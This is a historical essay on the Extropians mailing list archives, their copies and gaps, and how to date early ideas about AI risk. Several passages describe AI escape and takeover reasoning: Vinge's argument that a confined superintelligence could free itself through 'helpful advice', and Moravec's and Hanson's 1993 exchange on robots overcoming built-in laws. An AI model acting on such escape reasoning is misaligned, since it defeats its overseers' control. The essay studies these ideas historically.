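# The Extropians mailing list archives as a source for the history of AI risk

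## What the Extropians list was and what it means to date an idea

The Extropians list was an email discussion forum that began in 1991. The Extropy Institute, a Californian organisation of people who wanted to overcome human limits through technology, sponsored it. Subscribers wrote about life extension, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), nanotechnology, libertarian politics and artificial intelligence. Several of them went on to shape the debate about AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe for humanity, possibly extinction. People therefore often search the list's archives to find out who first had an idea about AI risk, and when.

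### Extropians, their magazine and their list

"Extropy" is a metaphor, the opposite of entropy. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defines it as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. Max More, a philosopher who had moved from Britain to California, led the movement. Extropians were transhumanists, who believed that people should use science and technology to go beyond the human condition, including ageing and death. More saw humanity as a transitional stage on the way to something "posthuman". He asked Extropians to dismiss gloom and defeatism and wrote that profound innovation excited rather than frightened them, though he also favoured developing powerful technologies carefully. Goertzel, an AI researcher with a close friend in the movement, described the vast majority of Extropians in *The Extropian Creed* (2000) as radical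 libertarians who wanted little or no government. Worries about AI therefore came up among people who already wanted more technology and less regulation.

Besides More, four members matter most to the history of AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young writer without formal schooling in the field, wanted to build a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than humans in almost every area) and later campaigned against building one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce in 1998. Robin Hanson, later an economist, was chief among the magazine's thinkers, according to The Observer's *The Tommorow People* (1995). Wei Dai, a cryptographer, eventually put a copy of the list's archive online.

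The magazine came first. More and Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, brought out *Extropy* in August or September 1988 in just 50 copies, by Goertzel's account. Reboil's *Extropy*, a wiki page, lists 17 issues up to 1996. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, then announced a move to the Web and gave 1991 as the founding year of the email list. The Institute is harder to date. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, says More and Morrow founded it in 1992, while Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* gives 1990, so the sources disagree on whether the Institute predates its list. Yudkowsky (1999), an active member, asked his fellow subscribers in *History of ExI and Foresight?* where he could find accounts of the Institute's very early history.

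For its first few years the list was private. Burch, a director of the Institute, recalled in *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures* (1998) that only Institute members and other paying subscribers could use it, and that they mostly knew one another off the list. Around the middle of 1995 its managers changed the software and dropped the fee, and strangers began to join. The list grew large. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026) first covered about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 people over roughly eight years. Looking back in 2005, Bostrom admitted that the quality had varied, but thought the best discussions were in some respects far ahead of anything in printed books or journals. He had taken part in them, so he knew them well but was not a neutral judge.

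In *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*, the list's manager, McFadzean (1996), reposted the welcome message that new subscribers received. He recommended several books, including Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, on nanotechnology, and *Mind Children*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The message also quoted Hal Finney, a regular member, who warned newcomers that the answer to many questions would be to read the book first. A subscriber who mentioned superhuman robots in passing, without crediting anyone, may have expected every reader to know the idea from print. Whoever wrote the oldest list message containing an idea did not necessarily think of it.

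### How a mailing list worked in the 1990s

A newcomer joined the list by emailing the command "subscribe extropians" to Majordomo, the program that managed it. McFadzean (1996), in *Re: META: Majordomo list commands*, reprinted the program's instructions. Every message mailed to the list's address went to all subscribers, which left copies on many private computers as well as on the server, so a message missing from one place may survive in another. The software also altered each message so that replies went to the whole list, and anyone who wanted to answer only the writer had to type in the address by hand. McFadzean told members in the welcome message to take their quarrels to private email, which a list archive does not contain.

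Every email opens with a header that gives its sender, date, subject and route. *(Fwd) PARTY* (Whitaker, 1994) is an invitation to a party on the eve of the first Extropian conference. Its header shows Whitaker's address, the addresses of the three lists it was sent to, and the time, 6:45 a.m. on 29 April, seven hours behind Greenwich. Machines that relay a message add lines beginning with "Received", which give their own record of the time.

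Messages that answer one another form a thread and usually share a subject line, with "Re:" in front of it. A reply normally quotes parts of the message before it, with ">" at the start of each quoted line and another ">" for each further level of quotation. In a short quarrel about politics, Bostrom (1997) wrote on 30 October, in *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, that extropianism, unlike transhumanism in general, included the doctrine that something like anarcho-capitalism (a market society without a state) was a good thing. More objected. The next day Bostrom called his own lines confused and apologised. His original sentence appears in that apology with three marks, because he was quoting More, who was quoting another subscriber, who was quoting Bostrom. More answered on 2 November, again quoting both men. A search for "anarcho-capitalism" therefore finds the term in messages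 that reject or withdraw the claim as well as in the one that made it.

A smaller problem in the same exchange is that a message's date can depend on the time zone. The archive dates Bostrom's apology to 17:31 on 31 October, in US Mountain time, and More quoted it with the same moment in Greenwich time, 12:31 a.m. on 1 November.

Subscribers who did not want dozens of separate emails a day could take the digest, a single email that bundles many list messages. Russell (2000), in *Re: Extropians Mailing List --Approval Procedure*, was still dealing with a subscriber who had tried to switch from digest to regular format. *Digest Message Format* (Wancho, 1990) describes the usual format. Each enclosed message keeps its date, sender, recipients, subject and identification number, but whoever makes the digest should discard the other header lines, especially the "Received" lines, which record the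 message's route. A subscriber who saved only digests in that format therefore has the text and stated date of each message, but not the routing record needed to check them.

A program called hypermail generated the web archive. Tom Gruber wrote the original at Enterprise Integration Technologies (EIT), and *ANNOUNCE: Hypermail in C* (Hughes 1994) presented a rewritten version in July 1994. Hypermail reads a mailbox, a single file of messages stored one after another, and turns each message into a web page with links to its neighbours and to the message it answers. It also builds indexes by date, thread, subject and author. According to EIT's *Hypermail 1.02*, the program's manual, the date index follows the time the mail system received a message, not the time the author wrote it. Whoever sets up the archive decides whether the pages show the header lines. At the foot of each page, hypermail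 prints the date it made the page. On Extropians messages from 1996 and 1999 alike, that date is 1 November 2002, which a hasty reader can mistake for the date of the message.

### The ideas in dispute

Most arguments about priority concern four ideas, which are easy to run together.

A self-improving AI is a program that can rewrite its own code to become more intelligent, then use that added intelligence to improve itself again. Yudkowsky called the initial program a "seed AI", which Goertzel described in 2000 as a simple program of moderate intelligence that could modify itself. Yudkowsky recommended building one at the time, because he thought a computer smarter than people could work out life extension, nanotechnology and other advances for them. An early message about seed AI is therefore good evidence for dating the idea of self-improving AI, but it doesn't show that the message's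 author feared it.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, expected the human era to end shortly afterwards, but that could happen without a hostile superintelligence, meaning one that acts against people. In the same year, Moravec told the writer Mark Dery that it did not matter what people did, since they would be left behind like the second stage of a rocket. Goertzel, who quotes the interview, found this disturbing, but Moravec evidently did not. Anyone who lists Moravec as an early thinker about AI risk has to decide whether a calm forecast of humanity's replacement counts as a warning.

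Confinement is the proposal to let a powerful AI affect the world only through a narrow channel, such as answers on a screen. Drexler argued that people could confine such machines and safely use their results. Vinge thought this impractical, and *satchlj's shortform* quotes his reason. He imagined you locked in your home, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. In a year, they would do about as much thinking as you do in half a minute. Vinge argued that over some years of your own time, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. The masters keep the prisoner for the sake of the advice, so they cannot close the channel without giving it up.

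An AI with an arbitrary goal can be dangerous without being hostile. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, so it turns everything it can reach into them, including the atoms in human bodies. Bostrom made the example popular, but it is unclear who came up with it. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that at a debate in January 2026, both Yudkowsky and Anders Sandberg, another regular of the list, said they might have originated it. A message from the 1990s about robots that hate humanity would not settle the question, because the AI in the example doesn't hate anyone.

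### Four meanings of "first appearance"

In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) compiled a timeline of ideas about AI risk up to 1993 and found that they had not appeared all at once in a few minds. When a reader doubted that such scholarship had any practical use, Muehlhauser replied that it could reduce hero worship and help people estimate how often thinkers reach the same conclusion independently. That estimate goes wrong if the dates on the timeline record different kinds of event. "First appearance" can mean the first use of a word, the first statement of a concept, the first full argument, or the first surviving mention.

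Words are the easiest to search for. Lifeboat Foundation notes that Diane Duane used "extropy" to signify a transhuman destiny in *The Wounded Sky*, a Star Trek novel of 1983. That was five years before the first issue of More's magazine. The novel has priority only for the word in that sense, because the principles of the philosophy took shape in the late 1980s, according to Extropy Institute's *Support our future*.

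A concept can also be much older than the words people now use for it. LessWrong's *History of AI risk thought* begins with Samuel Butler, who suggested in "Darwin Among the Machines" (1863) that machines could eventually replace humans as the dominant agents on Earth. Butler wrote about ninety years before anyone spoke of "artificial intelligence", so a search for that phrase would miss him.

To remark that a clever machine would escape confinement is to state a concept. A full argument also needs reasons that a critic could attack one by one. Vinge's passage on confinement is a full argument because he took up Drexler's proposal, supplied a premise about speed of thought and concluded from it that the machine would escape. He may not have been the first to argue this. A subscriber could have made the same case on the Extropians list in 1992, when the list was private and members could not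 pass on a message without its author's permission.

The first surviving mention of an idea has to be kept apart from the rest because it is only the earliest message that can now be found, and somebody may have written an earlier one. NetSurfer (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, forwarded a count of the list's recent traffic, 24 messages by 21 people, to the Cypherpunks, a mailing list about cryptography and privacy. If no older copy of such a count turned up, this would be the first surviving one. It is unlikely to be the first compiled, since the statistics are labelled weekly in its heading and NetSurfer joked that the list had gone quiet since another member left. The same caution applies to any idea about AI whose oldest known message dates from the second half of 1996, because the public archive starts in July of that year, when the list had been running for about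 five years.

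## The public archive from July 1996 and its copies

The public archive begins in July 1996, when David McFadzean, the Extropy Institute's new list administrator, took over the list and moved it to a machine he managed at lucifer.com. On 25 July he told subscribers where they could read its messages on the Web. That evening More also mentioned the archive when he posted the Extropian Principles for newer subscribers who might never have read them. On 2 August Tim Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, quoted McFadzean's announcement and said the address had worked when he tried it. The next day More (1996), in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, described the archive as a couple of weeks old.

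The archive probably starts at 10:39 a.m. on 25 July 1996, the day of McFadzean's announcement. That time comes from an index page headed *Extropians* in a later copy of the archive. The page lists 1,633 messages, whose subjects show that they come from August 2000, but the date range at its head runs from that time in 1996 to 7 February 2036, which makes sense only for the archive as a whole. The end date must come from a message sent by a computer with a wrong clock.

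### From lucifer.com to Wei Dai's mirror

McFadzean later offered the same messages in other forms. In *ANNOUNCE: ExI BBS*, McFadzean (2002) announced to the list in April 2002 a bulletin board with a complete archive from July 1996 on. Everyone who had ever posted to the list already had an account there. Messages posted to the board also went to the list, and vice versa, so some emails in the archive began as board posts. The announcement is one of them, and it still contains stray backslashes and the board's codes for italics. By the end of 2002 Javien, a company McFadzean was associated with, had its own archive. That December, one subscriber searched Google for his own name and found his recent posts there, though he noticed that Javien did not always capture the list's messages.

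People today read rebuilt pages, not the ones Freeman tried in 1996. On 1 and 2 November 2002, somebody evidently ran the stored mail through hypermail in date order and rebuilt more than six years of pages in under a day. According to the footers on the copy at diyhpl.us, Freeman's message got its page at 2:35 p.m. on 1 November, a message from June 1999 half an hour later, and McFadzean's announcement of April 2002 at 9:13 the next morning. After that, new messages got pages as they arrived. The footer on one from August 2003 is less than ten minutes later than the time its author sent it.

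Ten years after the rebuild, nobody could find these messages through Google because the site's robots.txt file told search engines to skip the list archive. Wei Dai, who pointed this out, did not know why the archive was excluded. The exclusion matters for older claims about who said what first, because a Google search in 2010 would have returned nothing from the Extropians list even for a phrase that subscribers had used every week.

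Luke Muehlhauser downloaded the archive from lucifer.com for his timeline of ideas about AI risk and uploaded it for his readers in 2012. Dai then made a mirror, extropians.weidai.com. He kept its files on the code-sharing site GitHub, which hosted the mirror for free, and planned to submit the pages to Google. People usually link to the mirror when they cite an old message.

Muehlhauser had told readers that the discussions before 1998 were private by agreement among subscribers, and that he had collected every post he could find from 1998 onward. Dai found posts from 1996 and 1997 in the same download and asked why Muehlhauser thought they were private. The private period had in fact ended in mid-1996. A historian who relied on Muehlhauser's date would skip the first seventeen months of the public archive, perhaps 25,000 messages if traffic was near its long-run average.

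### The raw data and the two versions at diyhpl.us

McFadzean's raw data is also on GitHub, in a repository (a shared folder that records every change to its files) named macterra/extropians. It lacks hypermail's links and indexes, so it is awkward to read but convenient for a program that counts or sorts messages. In Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, Giulio Prisco, a member since the 1990s, described a GitHub repository named Extropians, open to contributors, with a list archive from 1996 to 2003. He probably meant the same repository.

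The programmer Bryan Bishop's site, diyhpl.us, has two versions of the archive. One has a folder for each month and consists of the pages that hypermail rebuilt in 2002 and early 2003. The other is a copy of the lucifer.com site, with a folder for each quarter. The same message can have a different file number in each version, as does *Re: Nextropians*, in which More (1999) reassured Yudkowsky about the fate of the list's earliest years. A reader therefore can't work out a message's address in one version from a link to the other. A citation should give the message's sender, date and subject, because those identify it in every copy.

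The versions also show times differently. The quarterly version dates the Yudkowsky message that More was answering to 5:57 a.m. on 16 June 1999, five hours behind Greenwich, as Yudkowsky's computer recorded it. The monthly version converts every time to US Mountain time, the server's time zone, and omits the sender's. This matters mainly when two people posted the same idea within hours of each other, or when someone wants to check that a message came from where its author was living.

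All these copies descend from McFadzean's server, so a sentence that appears in Dai's mirror, in the raw data and in both versions at diyhpl.us still has only one source. Agreement among the copies shows that nobody has altered the text since they diverged, but any message the server failed to store will be missing from all four. Only an email that a subscriber saved at the time would be independent evidence.

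### From the old list to extropy-chat

The old list ran until at least 3 August 2003, when John Grigg (2003) posted *Physical Immortality magazine debut*. The page for that message in Dai's mirror links to a later one, "Why I think extropianism is hardly a new philosophy". According to Turing Church, the official archive of extropy-chat, the successor list, starts in October 2003. The gap between the two archives is therefore about two months, and less than three even if the first message to extropy-chat came on 31 October.

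In 2026, a member who had posted to both lists recalled a much longer gap, with extropy-chat starting about a year and a half after Dai's mirror ended. That would put the mirror's end in the spring of 2002, but it contains posts from March 2003, a conference programme that James Hughes sent on 11 April 2003 (*Papers at Transvision 2003 USA, June 27-29, Yale*), and Grigg's message from August 2003. The member was right that one list succeeded the other. He remembered that the old list had run into technical trouble and started again on a new platform with many of the same people, which fits a break of two months better than one of eighteen.

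The number of messages lost in the gap depends on what went wrong. If the old list kept going at its summer pace until extropy-chat opened, about 3,000 messages are missing. If the server failed in August and nobody could post, almost none are. A subscriber who still has email from those weeks could show which happened.

Unlike the old archive, the new one uses Pipermail, the archiving program that comes with the Mailman list software. Pipermail gives each message its own page with a running number, shows times in Greenwich time, stores attachments separately and replaces the "@" in email addresses with "at". In *ANNOUNCE: Extropy Institute's Future*, message number 26,625, Natasha Vita-More (2006) told members on 3 May 2006 that the Institute was closing. If the numbers run from the list's first day, subscribers had sent an average of about 28 messages a day, roughly half the traffic of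 the old list.

### Thin and missing months

A month-by-month count would be the proper test for gaps in the public archive. Three rougher figures are available, and they agree closely. The first count of the whole old archive, about 130,000 messages, works out at 51 a day from 25 July 1996 to 3 August 2003. The *Extropians* index for August 2000 gives 53 a day. For the archive's last summer, the rate can be worked out from the file numbers in Dai's mirror. Hughes's programme is number 6,250 and Grigg's advertisement is number 12,386, which gives about 54 messages a day between them. Traffic was not declining before the list stopped, and there is no sign that a large block of messages is missing.

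Such figures would not reveal a lost week, or a thin month offset by a busy one. Neither of the two shorter samples comes from before 2000, so only the overall average covers the early public years. The totals are also slightly unreliable. In August 2000 subscribers posted under subject lines such as "Is it just me?/DUPE FILTER" and "META: Recent posts are not Duplicates", and if some messages did reach the archive twice, that month's total is too high. Sorting by the sender's clock will also put messages with a wrong date, like the one dated 2036, in the wrong month.

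Some discussion may never have reached the public archive. In May 1998, *META: Extropians list to become two lists* (More 1998) announced a plan to split the list and create a second one, Extropians-Select, for members of the Institute only. An archive of the open list would not include messages sent only to Extropians-Select. If the plan went ahead and the more committed members moved their arguments there, the public archive for 1998 would contain only part of what they wrote, with no indication that anything was missing.

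A year later More (1999), in *META: New horizons for the Extropians list*, suggested shutting the main list down for a while. He was uncomfortable that people took it for a main feature of the Institute, and wanted time to rethink its purpose. Judging by the total for August 2000, the main list was at full strength fourteen months later. More also mentioned an earlier list for finished papers and essays, ExI-Essay, which he thought the Institute might revive. An early argument about AI could also have appeared there, and ExI-Essay was probably a better place than the main list for an argument worked out at length.

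In *The Origin of Tech Species*, a conversation with James Douglas, the journalist Elmo Keep described the list as surviving in various partial dumps, with no complete archive and much of it lost offline or behind dead links. Her description is fair for the list's whole life since 1991, but for July 1996 to August 2003 the evidence favours McFadzean, who called his archive complete.

### Boyd Kane's interface

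The newest copy is also the easiest to use. Boyd Kane became curious about the list but found Dai's index hard to navigate and the raw data bare, so in 2026 he built a website for the archive with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The first version held only the old list. Kane said it covered roughly eight years, which is right if one counts calendar years from 1996 to 2003, but the messages span only about seven. The member who gave the long estimate of the gap then told him about extropy-chat, and Kane added its archive as well. This brought the total to 256,000 messages, nearly half of them from the newer list.

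A reader can follow a thread or see everything that one person wrote, and better-known authors have a link to a personal website or a Wikipedia article. A glossary explains jargon of the time, such as GMI for "guaranteed minimal income". Most links in the messages have stopped working over twenty years, so Kane added a box symbol beside each one, linking to the Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages. These copies can matter a good deal for the history of an idea, because subscribers often linked to an essay on their own website and discussed it on the list without copying the text.

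Kane also made a map of the archive. He used a language model to turn each message into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents what the text is about, so messages on similar subjects have similar numbers. He then used a method called UMAP to reduce each list to a position on a flat map, keeping similar messages near one another. When a reader points at a message, the map highlights the rest of its thread. Kane later added a three-dimensional version. He labelled the clusters and tagged messages by keyword to help people search.

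Kane's interface is a step further from the original emails than Dai's mirror. He tidied up how messages show whom they are answering, which makes long exchanges much easier to read but changes the layout the author sent. A historian should use the mirror or the raw data for exact quotations and for disputes over who wrote a quoted line. Kane has also said that he may not update the site regularly, so a search there may miss extropy-chat messages newer than his last import.

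The table sets the copies side by side. Where a copy has no published total, it gives whatever count exists.

| Copy | Host | Years | Format | Messages | Working in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original archive | lucifer.com | July 1996 to 2003 | Hypermail pages | About 130,000 | Unconfirmed |
| Muehlhauser's download | His own upload, 2012 | 1996 to 2003 | Files from lucifer.com | No total | Unconfirmed |
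| Dai's mirror | extropians.weidai.com, on GitHub | July 1996 to at least 3 August 2003 | Hypermail pages | No separate total | Yes |
| McFadzean's raw data | GitHub, macterra/extropians | 1996 to 2003 | Raw data | About 130,000 | Online earlier in 2026 |
| Monthly version | diyhpl.us | July 1996 to at least 2002 | Hypermail pages in monthly folders | 1,633 in August 2000 | Yes |
| Quarterly version | diyhpl.us | Includes 1999 | Copy of lucifer.com in quarterly folders | No total | Yes |
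| Extropy-chat archive | lists.extropy.org | October 2003 onward | Pipermail pages | About 126,000 when Kane added it | Yes |
| Kane's interface | extropians.boydkane.com | 1996 to 2026, with the gap in 2003 | Searchable website with a map | 256,000 | Online earlier in 2026 |

### Who keeps the copies running

In a 2006 message that Turing Church quotes, Hal Finney urged that "we should make sure that what remains is not lost". Since then a handful of individuals have done the preservation work, mostly without support from any organisation.

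McFadzean is responsible for the original site and the raw data. If lucifer.com went offline for good, the messages would survive in the other copies, but every link to the original addresses would break, including subscribers' links to earlier discussions in their own posts. The raw data would be harder to replace, because it is the only one of these copies designed to be read by programs, and rebuilding it would require extracting the text from tens of thousands of web pages.

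Dai's mirror has two parts that could fail separately. GitHub stores the files, and anyone can copy the whole repository in a few minutes. The address extropians.weidai.com depends on a domain name that Dai has to renew. Renewal costs little. The domain name for SL4, the mailing list on the singularity that Yudkowsky founded in 2000, cost a little over $8 a year. If Dai stopped paying, the messages would still be on GitHub, but links to the mirror in footnotes and blog posts would break, and its pages would drop out of Google until somebody put them up at a new address.

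Of these, only Bishop's site lets a reader compare the monthly and quarterly versions directly. Without it, the senders' own time zones might survive only in the raw data or in any pages of the older type in Dai's mirror.

Kane's site runs on a small server. If the site closed, readers would lose the map, the glossary and the combined view of both lists, but no original text from before October 2003.

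The extropy-chat archive is at greater risk of being lost. Vita-More wrote that the Institute's board had voted unanimously to close the Institute and would turn its website into a reference library. The list continued under its later name, ExI-Chat, and its archive has now lasted twenty years longer than the Institute. If whoever maintains the server stopped doing so, Kane's import would preserve the messages up to his last update. Later ones would exist only in subscribers' mailboxes, as messages from the Extropians list's first five years did.

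## The private years from 1991 to 1996: what was lost and what has surfaced

The public archive lacks the Extropians list's first five years because, until mid-1996, the list's rules prohibited passing a message on to an outsider without its author's permission. Several people kept the messages, and a small part of them, from the summer of 1993, is now on the Web. These include an argument about how to control AIs that took place three years before the public archive begins.

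### The permission rule

Harry Shapiro, who ran the list in 1993, advertised its privacy. His signature on an April message to the Cypherpunks described the Extropians list as private communication for the Extropian community since 1991 (Shapiro 1993). In the same message, he said he had asked a correspondent to make public the mail of another list, which was connected with Clipper, the US government's new encryption chip.

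Extropy Institute's *Extropians Digest V93 #0394* (1993), sent in mid-July, opens with a note reminding subscribers that the list was private and that they must not forward messages without their authors' permission. At least one member also added a line to the headers of his own messages, asking people to redistribute them only with permission. Because each author had to give permission, the Institute could not release the old messages when it opened the list to the public in 1996.

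Nobody has given a clear reason for the rule. In his August 1996 message, Freeman wrote that he had once asked, and that at least one person who knew had refused to tell him. He saw two advantages to the rule but didn't think either explained it. Members could state their views with some confidence that their employers would not hear of them, though he thought an anonymous remailer, a service that strips the sender's name from an email, was safer than trusting every subscriber. Some members also believed they could send copyrighted material to a private list because this was not publishing, a claim he found dubious. The person who refused to answer had mentioned AMIX, the American Information Exchange, a defunct online market for information, so Freeman guessed that the list had once been open and that somebody had tried to sell its archives there.

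More did not recall anything like that. He didn't think members had ever considered the list open, though individuals might have hoped to sell their own restricted writings on AMIX. He added that nothing about the rule was secret, and invited others who had helped to make it to say what they remembered. More is the better witness, since he led the organisation behind the list and Freeman was reasoning from a hint. More gave no reason for the rule either, but his remark about restricted writings suggests that members who hoped to sell their essays would not have wanted subscribers to pass them round for free.

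Freeman's account of the consequences was better supported. Anyone who put the old messages on the Web would have to get permission from many people, or take the blame for not asking. He therefore considered anything of value from the private list "essentially lost".

### More's disks and the plan to open them

The messages still existed. On 3 August 1996 More told a subscriber that there was no archive for the first five years, and suggested that members add their most significant old posts to the new one, quoting other people only with their consent. Eight days later he wrote that he had almost all the postings from those years. Most were on floppy disks, and he said he would soon move them to a Zip disk, which held about as much as seventy floppies. The two statements are compatible if by "archive" he meant a collection that other people could consult, but the word's double meaning later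 caused trouble.

More's second message answered Robin Hanson, who had proposed a practical way around the rule. Hal Finney had been reading some very old posts and was considering reposting a few. Hanson, who had many megabytes of saved messages himself, thought it would be more efficient to deal with all the old posts at once. Members would send their saved messages to one volunteer, with permission to publish whatever they had written themselves. A program would then delete from the pooled collection everything written by people who had not agreed, including passages quoted in other members' messages.

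Max More supported the idea strongly. He wanted several volunteers, so that one could coordinate while others traced former members. If a really good post quoted somebody they couldn't find, he was willing to cut the quotation, though he admitted this would leave some messages slightly puzzling.

The program would have done even more harm to the history of ideas. Suppose one member had stated an idea in 1992 and refused permission, while three members who replied had agreed. The program would have deleted the original message and every quotation from it but kept the replies, and one of the three members who wrote them might now be credited with the idea.

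The plan seems never to have been carried out. On 23 August, a subscriber complained that the list's policy kept him from excellent technical material in the old archives. More (1996) replied in *Extropians list archives*, still asking who had volunteered. He offered almost everything he had to anyone willing to pick out good posts and write to their authors, but no collection of selected posts is known. Ten years later, in the message that Turing Church quotes, Finney blamed a policy of "quasi-secrecy" for the loss of much of the early discussion and doubted that anyone could ever restore it.

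If Finney did repost some old messages in August 1996, they are in the public archive under their new dates. A few messages from the archive's first weeks may therefore contain text written several years earlier, so a historian who finds an idea there should check whether it was new when the message was sent.

### The exchange of June 1999

Three years after More described his floppies, Yudkowsky came to believe that nobody had kept the early messages. He had the impression that the list began in 1996. Harvey Newstrom, another subscriber, told him that it was older, but that in the early days only paying members could use it and they could not copy messages to anyone else. Newstrom added that the early days "were not archived" and that the archives were not published.

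Yudkowsky reacted with mock fury, much of it in capital letters. He could accept that disk space had been expensive and that members wanted privacy, but not that nobody had kept five years of posts by people he considered among the most intelligent on the planet. He compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria and said he would have to shoot Newstrom. About seventeen hours later, More told Yudkowsky to relax. More had practically all of the list since it began "in 1991 or 1992", and he believed at least a couple of other people did too.

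Newstrom's remark makes little sense if nobody had saved anything, because there would have been no archives to publish. He probably meant, as More had in 1996, that the early years had no archive for members to consult. More's answer also shows that he was unsure of the list's first year, though he had given it as 1991 two years earlier. Shapiro's signature is better evidence for 1991 because he was using it while the list was still young.

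The messages of August 1996 also show that Muehlhauser was wrong to date the end of the private period to 1998. Freeman was already calling the private list "the former list", and More told him that it had always been private but no longer was. Muehlhauser was right, though, that getting permission from everyone involved would be nearly impossible. Freeman had in effect said the same sixteen years earlier, when the authors would have been much easier to find.

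### Five digests from the summer of 1993

Some of the private messages have become public anyway. Bishop's site, diyhpl.us, has copies of old digests in disk folders. They include the July digest with the privacy notice, the *Extropians Digest* (1993) for 26 July, and the issues for 27 July, 1 August and 9 August. These five span a little over three weeks, and no issue from 1994 has turned up.

The number 0394 in the file name is an issue number, though it looks like March 1994. The digest's header gives the evening of 16 July 1993 in US Eastern time, which was already 17 July in Greenwich. It also gives the year as 373 P.N.O. in the Extropians' own calendar, which counts from Francis Bacon's *Novum Organum* of 1620 and so confirms 1993. Some messages inside the digests have misleading dates too. One subscriber's clock was a month slow, so a few of his July messages appear to come from June.

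The issue numbers don't show how many digests are missing. After number 394 the digest moved to another machine, and its numbers then followed the day of the year. The four later issues are numbers 206, 207, 212 and 220. Some issues also covered only part of a day. The issue for 27 July covers less than three hours of the previous afternoon, while the one for 1 August covers most of a day. Both are a little over 50,000 bytes long, so the software evidently closed a digest when it reached a certain size. The name of the 27 July file, DIG727 2, suggests that it was at least the second digest that day.

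The five digests list 84 messages in their tables of contents. The later public list averaged 51 messages a day, and at that rate 84 messages would be less than two days' traffic out of five years.

The copies very probably come from More's mailbox. Four headers list more@usc.edu as the recipient, and the fifth digest went through the same machine at the University of Southern California. All five have the status mark that a mail program adds when somebody opens a message. Four start with a label such as "Message 33", which gives the message's place in a mailbox. This fits More's statement that he kept the list on floppies. It is unknown how the digests got from his mailbox to a public website, or whether he or any of the authors agreed to it.

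Only the issue of 17 July contains the privacy notice. In the other four, that space is marked as having no administrative message, but the privacy rule applied to the whole list. A historian can respect the rule by paraphrasing the messages and naming only people with a public record on the subject, such as Hanson and Moravec. The sender's name matters little for finding out whether members were discussing an idea by a certain date.

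People who rely on search tools will miss the digests. Kane's *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* drew on the public archive and later on the extropy-chat archive, so a search of his site for something members discussed only in 1993 finds nothing.

### Dangerous AI in the digests

In the digest of 17 July, Hanson asked subscribers to name the biggest problems that might come from the technologies they expected. He thought a group that already took nanotechnology, AI and uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer) seriously had an advantage in thinking about the consequences. He argued that cautious people should begin with what could go wrong, because a few large losses can outweigh many gains. He judged the size of a problem by how severe the loss would be, how many people it would affect, how likely it was and how soon it might happen.

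Hanson offered twenty examples, and "insolent AI" comes third, after runaway nanomachines and sudden shifts in the balance of power. Bioweapons and wars with aliens come later, but nothing suggests that the order meant anything. He did not explain the phrase. The issue has two replies, both mainly about jobs. One subscriber, who worked in robotics, expected machines to replace about 90 per cent of the workforce in most countries and thought governments would fail to anticipate it. He believed the long run would be pleasant but the transition could be ugly. The other worried about a permanent underclass, and about people who might copy their own minds and use the copies as slaves. He also remarked, with some irony, that anyone who trusted spontaneous order should see no problem even in superior AIs replacing people. Hanson's phrase is therefore good evidence that disobedient AI was on a list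 of worries in July 1993, but he gave no argument for it.

The arguments came later that month, when Moravec sent the list a chapter of a book he was writing. The chapter has the same title as his *The Age of Robots*, dated June 1993, which is still on his university's website. In the chapter, robots take over so much of the work that people live on taxes paid by robot-run companies. The machines are kept safe by built-in laws, an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people. These laws would perhaps extend to the whole of corporate law. Companies would have to act together against outlaws, by force if necessary, and any company that grew too large would have to split up. People who wanted to become more than human would have to leave Earth. In space, former humans and former companies, which Moravec called Exes, would compete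 without effective restraints, and those that fell behind would probably be eaten.

Hanson reviewed the chapter in the *Extropians Digest* of 26 July. He asked why people with the power to impose the laws on Earth would not impose them throughout the solar system. He also asked why competition would spare the regulated society on Earth if it doomed the slower-growing, regulated societies in space. He suspected that Moravec was torn between two visions of the future and had put one on Earth and the other in space.

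Hanson's review contains a full argument about control. He identified the mechanism that would undo the safeguards, and a critic could dispute a specific step, for instance by showing that Earth would have enough of a head start to defend itself. He did not predict that the robots would exterminate anybody, and much of his review is about wages, cities and inequality.

Moravec largely conceded the point in the *Extropians Digest* of 27 July. He wrote that in the easiest future to foresee, the robots would take over as soon as they could and biological life would be finished. His scheme would only hold them off for a while, in one unusual place. He then posted the opening of the next chapter, a surviving description of self-improving AI from 1993, in which the Exes keep rebuilding themselves and each gain in intelligence speeds up the next. A wave of computation eventually spreads from them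 at nearly the speed of light, and the robots guarding Earth can't resist it because it converts the matter they are made of.

Moravec did not regard this as a catastrophe. He thought the old world, including its people, might carry on as a simulation inside the new minds, unaware that anything had happened. He estimated that the matter in a single human body could in principle store 10^45 bits and that describing every living person would take about 10^28, so such minds would have ample room for everyone. He also forecast humanity's replacement without warning against it in his interview with Dery that year.

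A much shorter message in the same digest is closer to later fears about AI. Subscribers had been discussing whether people could keep AIs enslaved by copying some and deleting others. The author thought this technique was powerful and monstrous, but doubted that it would work fast enough. He expected that by the time anybody wrote a program as capable as a human, many computers would already be able to run it, a situation that writers on AI risk now call a hardware overhang. AIs would therefore dominate the economy soon after the first one was created. He also thought that people would lose any chance of controlling AIs once a copy reached a public file server.

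Other members thought such worries were overdone. One, who counted himself among the sceptics, did not expect intelligent machines until computers were as complex as the brain, and thought they would probably resemble it in design. Another complained that many of the posts showed an almost Luddite anxiety about competition from robots. This complaint is useful to historians because it implies that there were many more anxious messages than the five digests contain.

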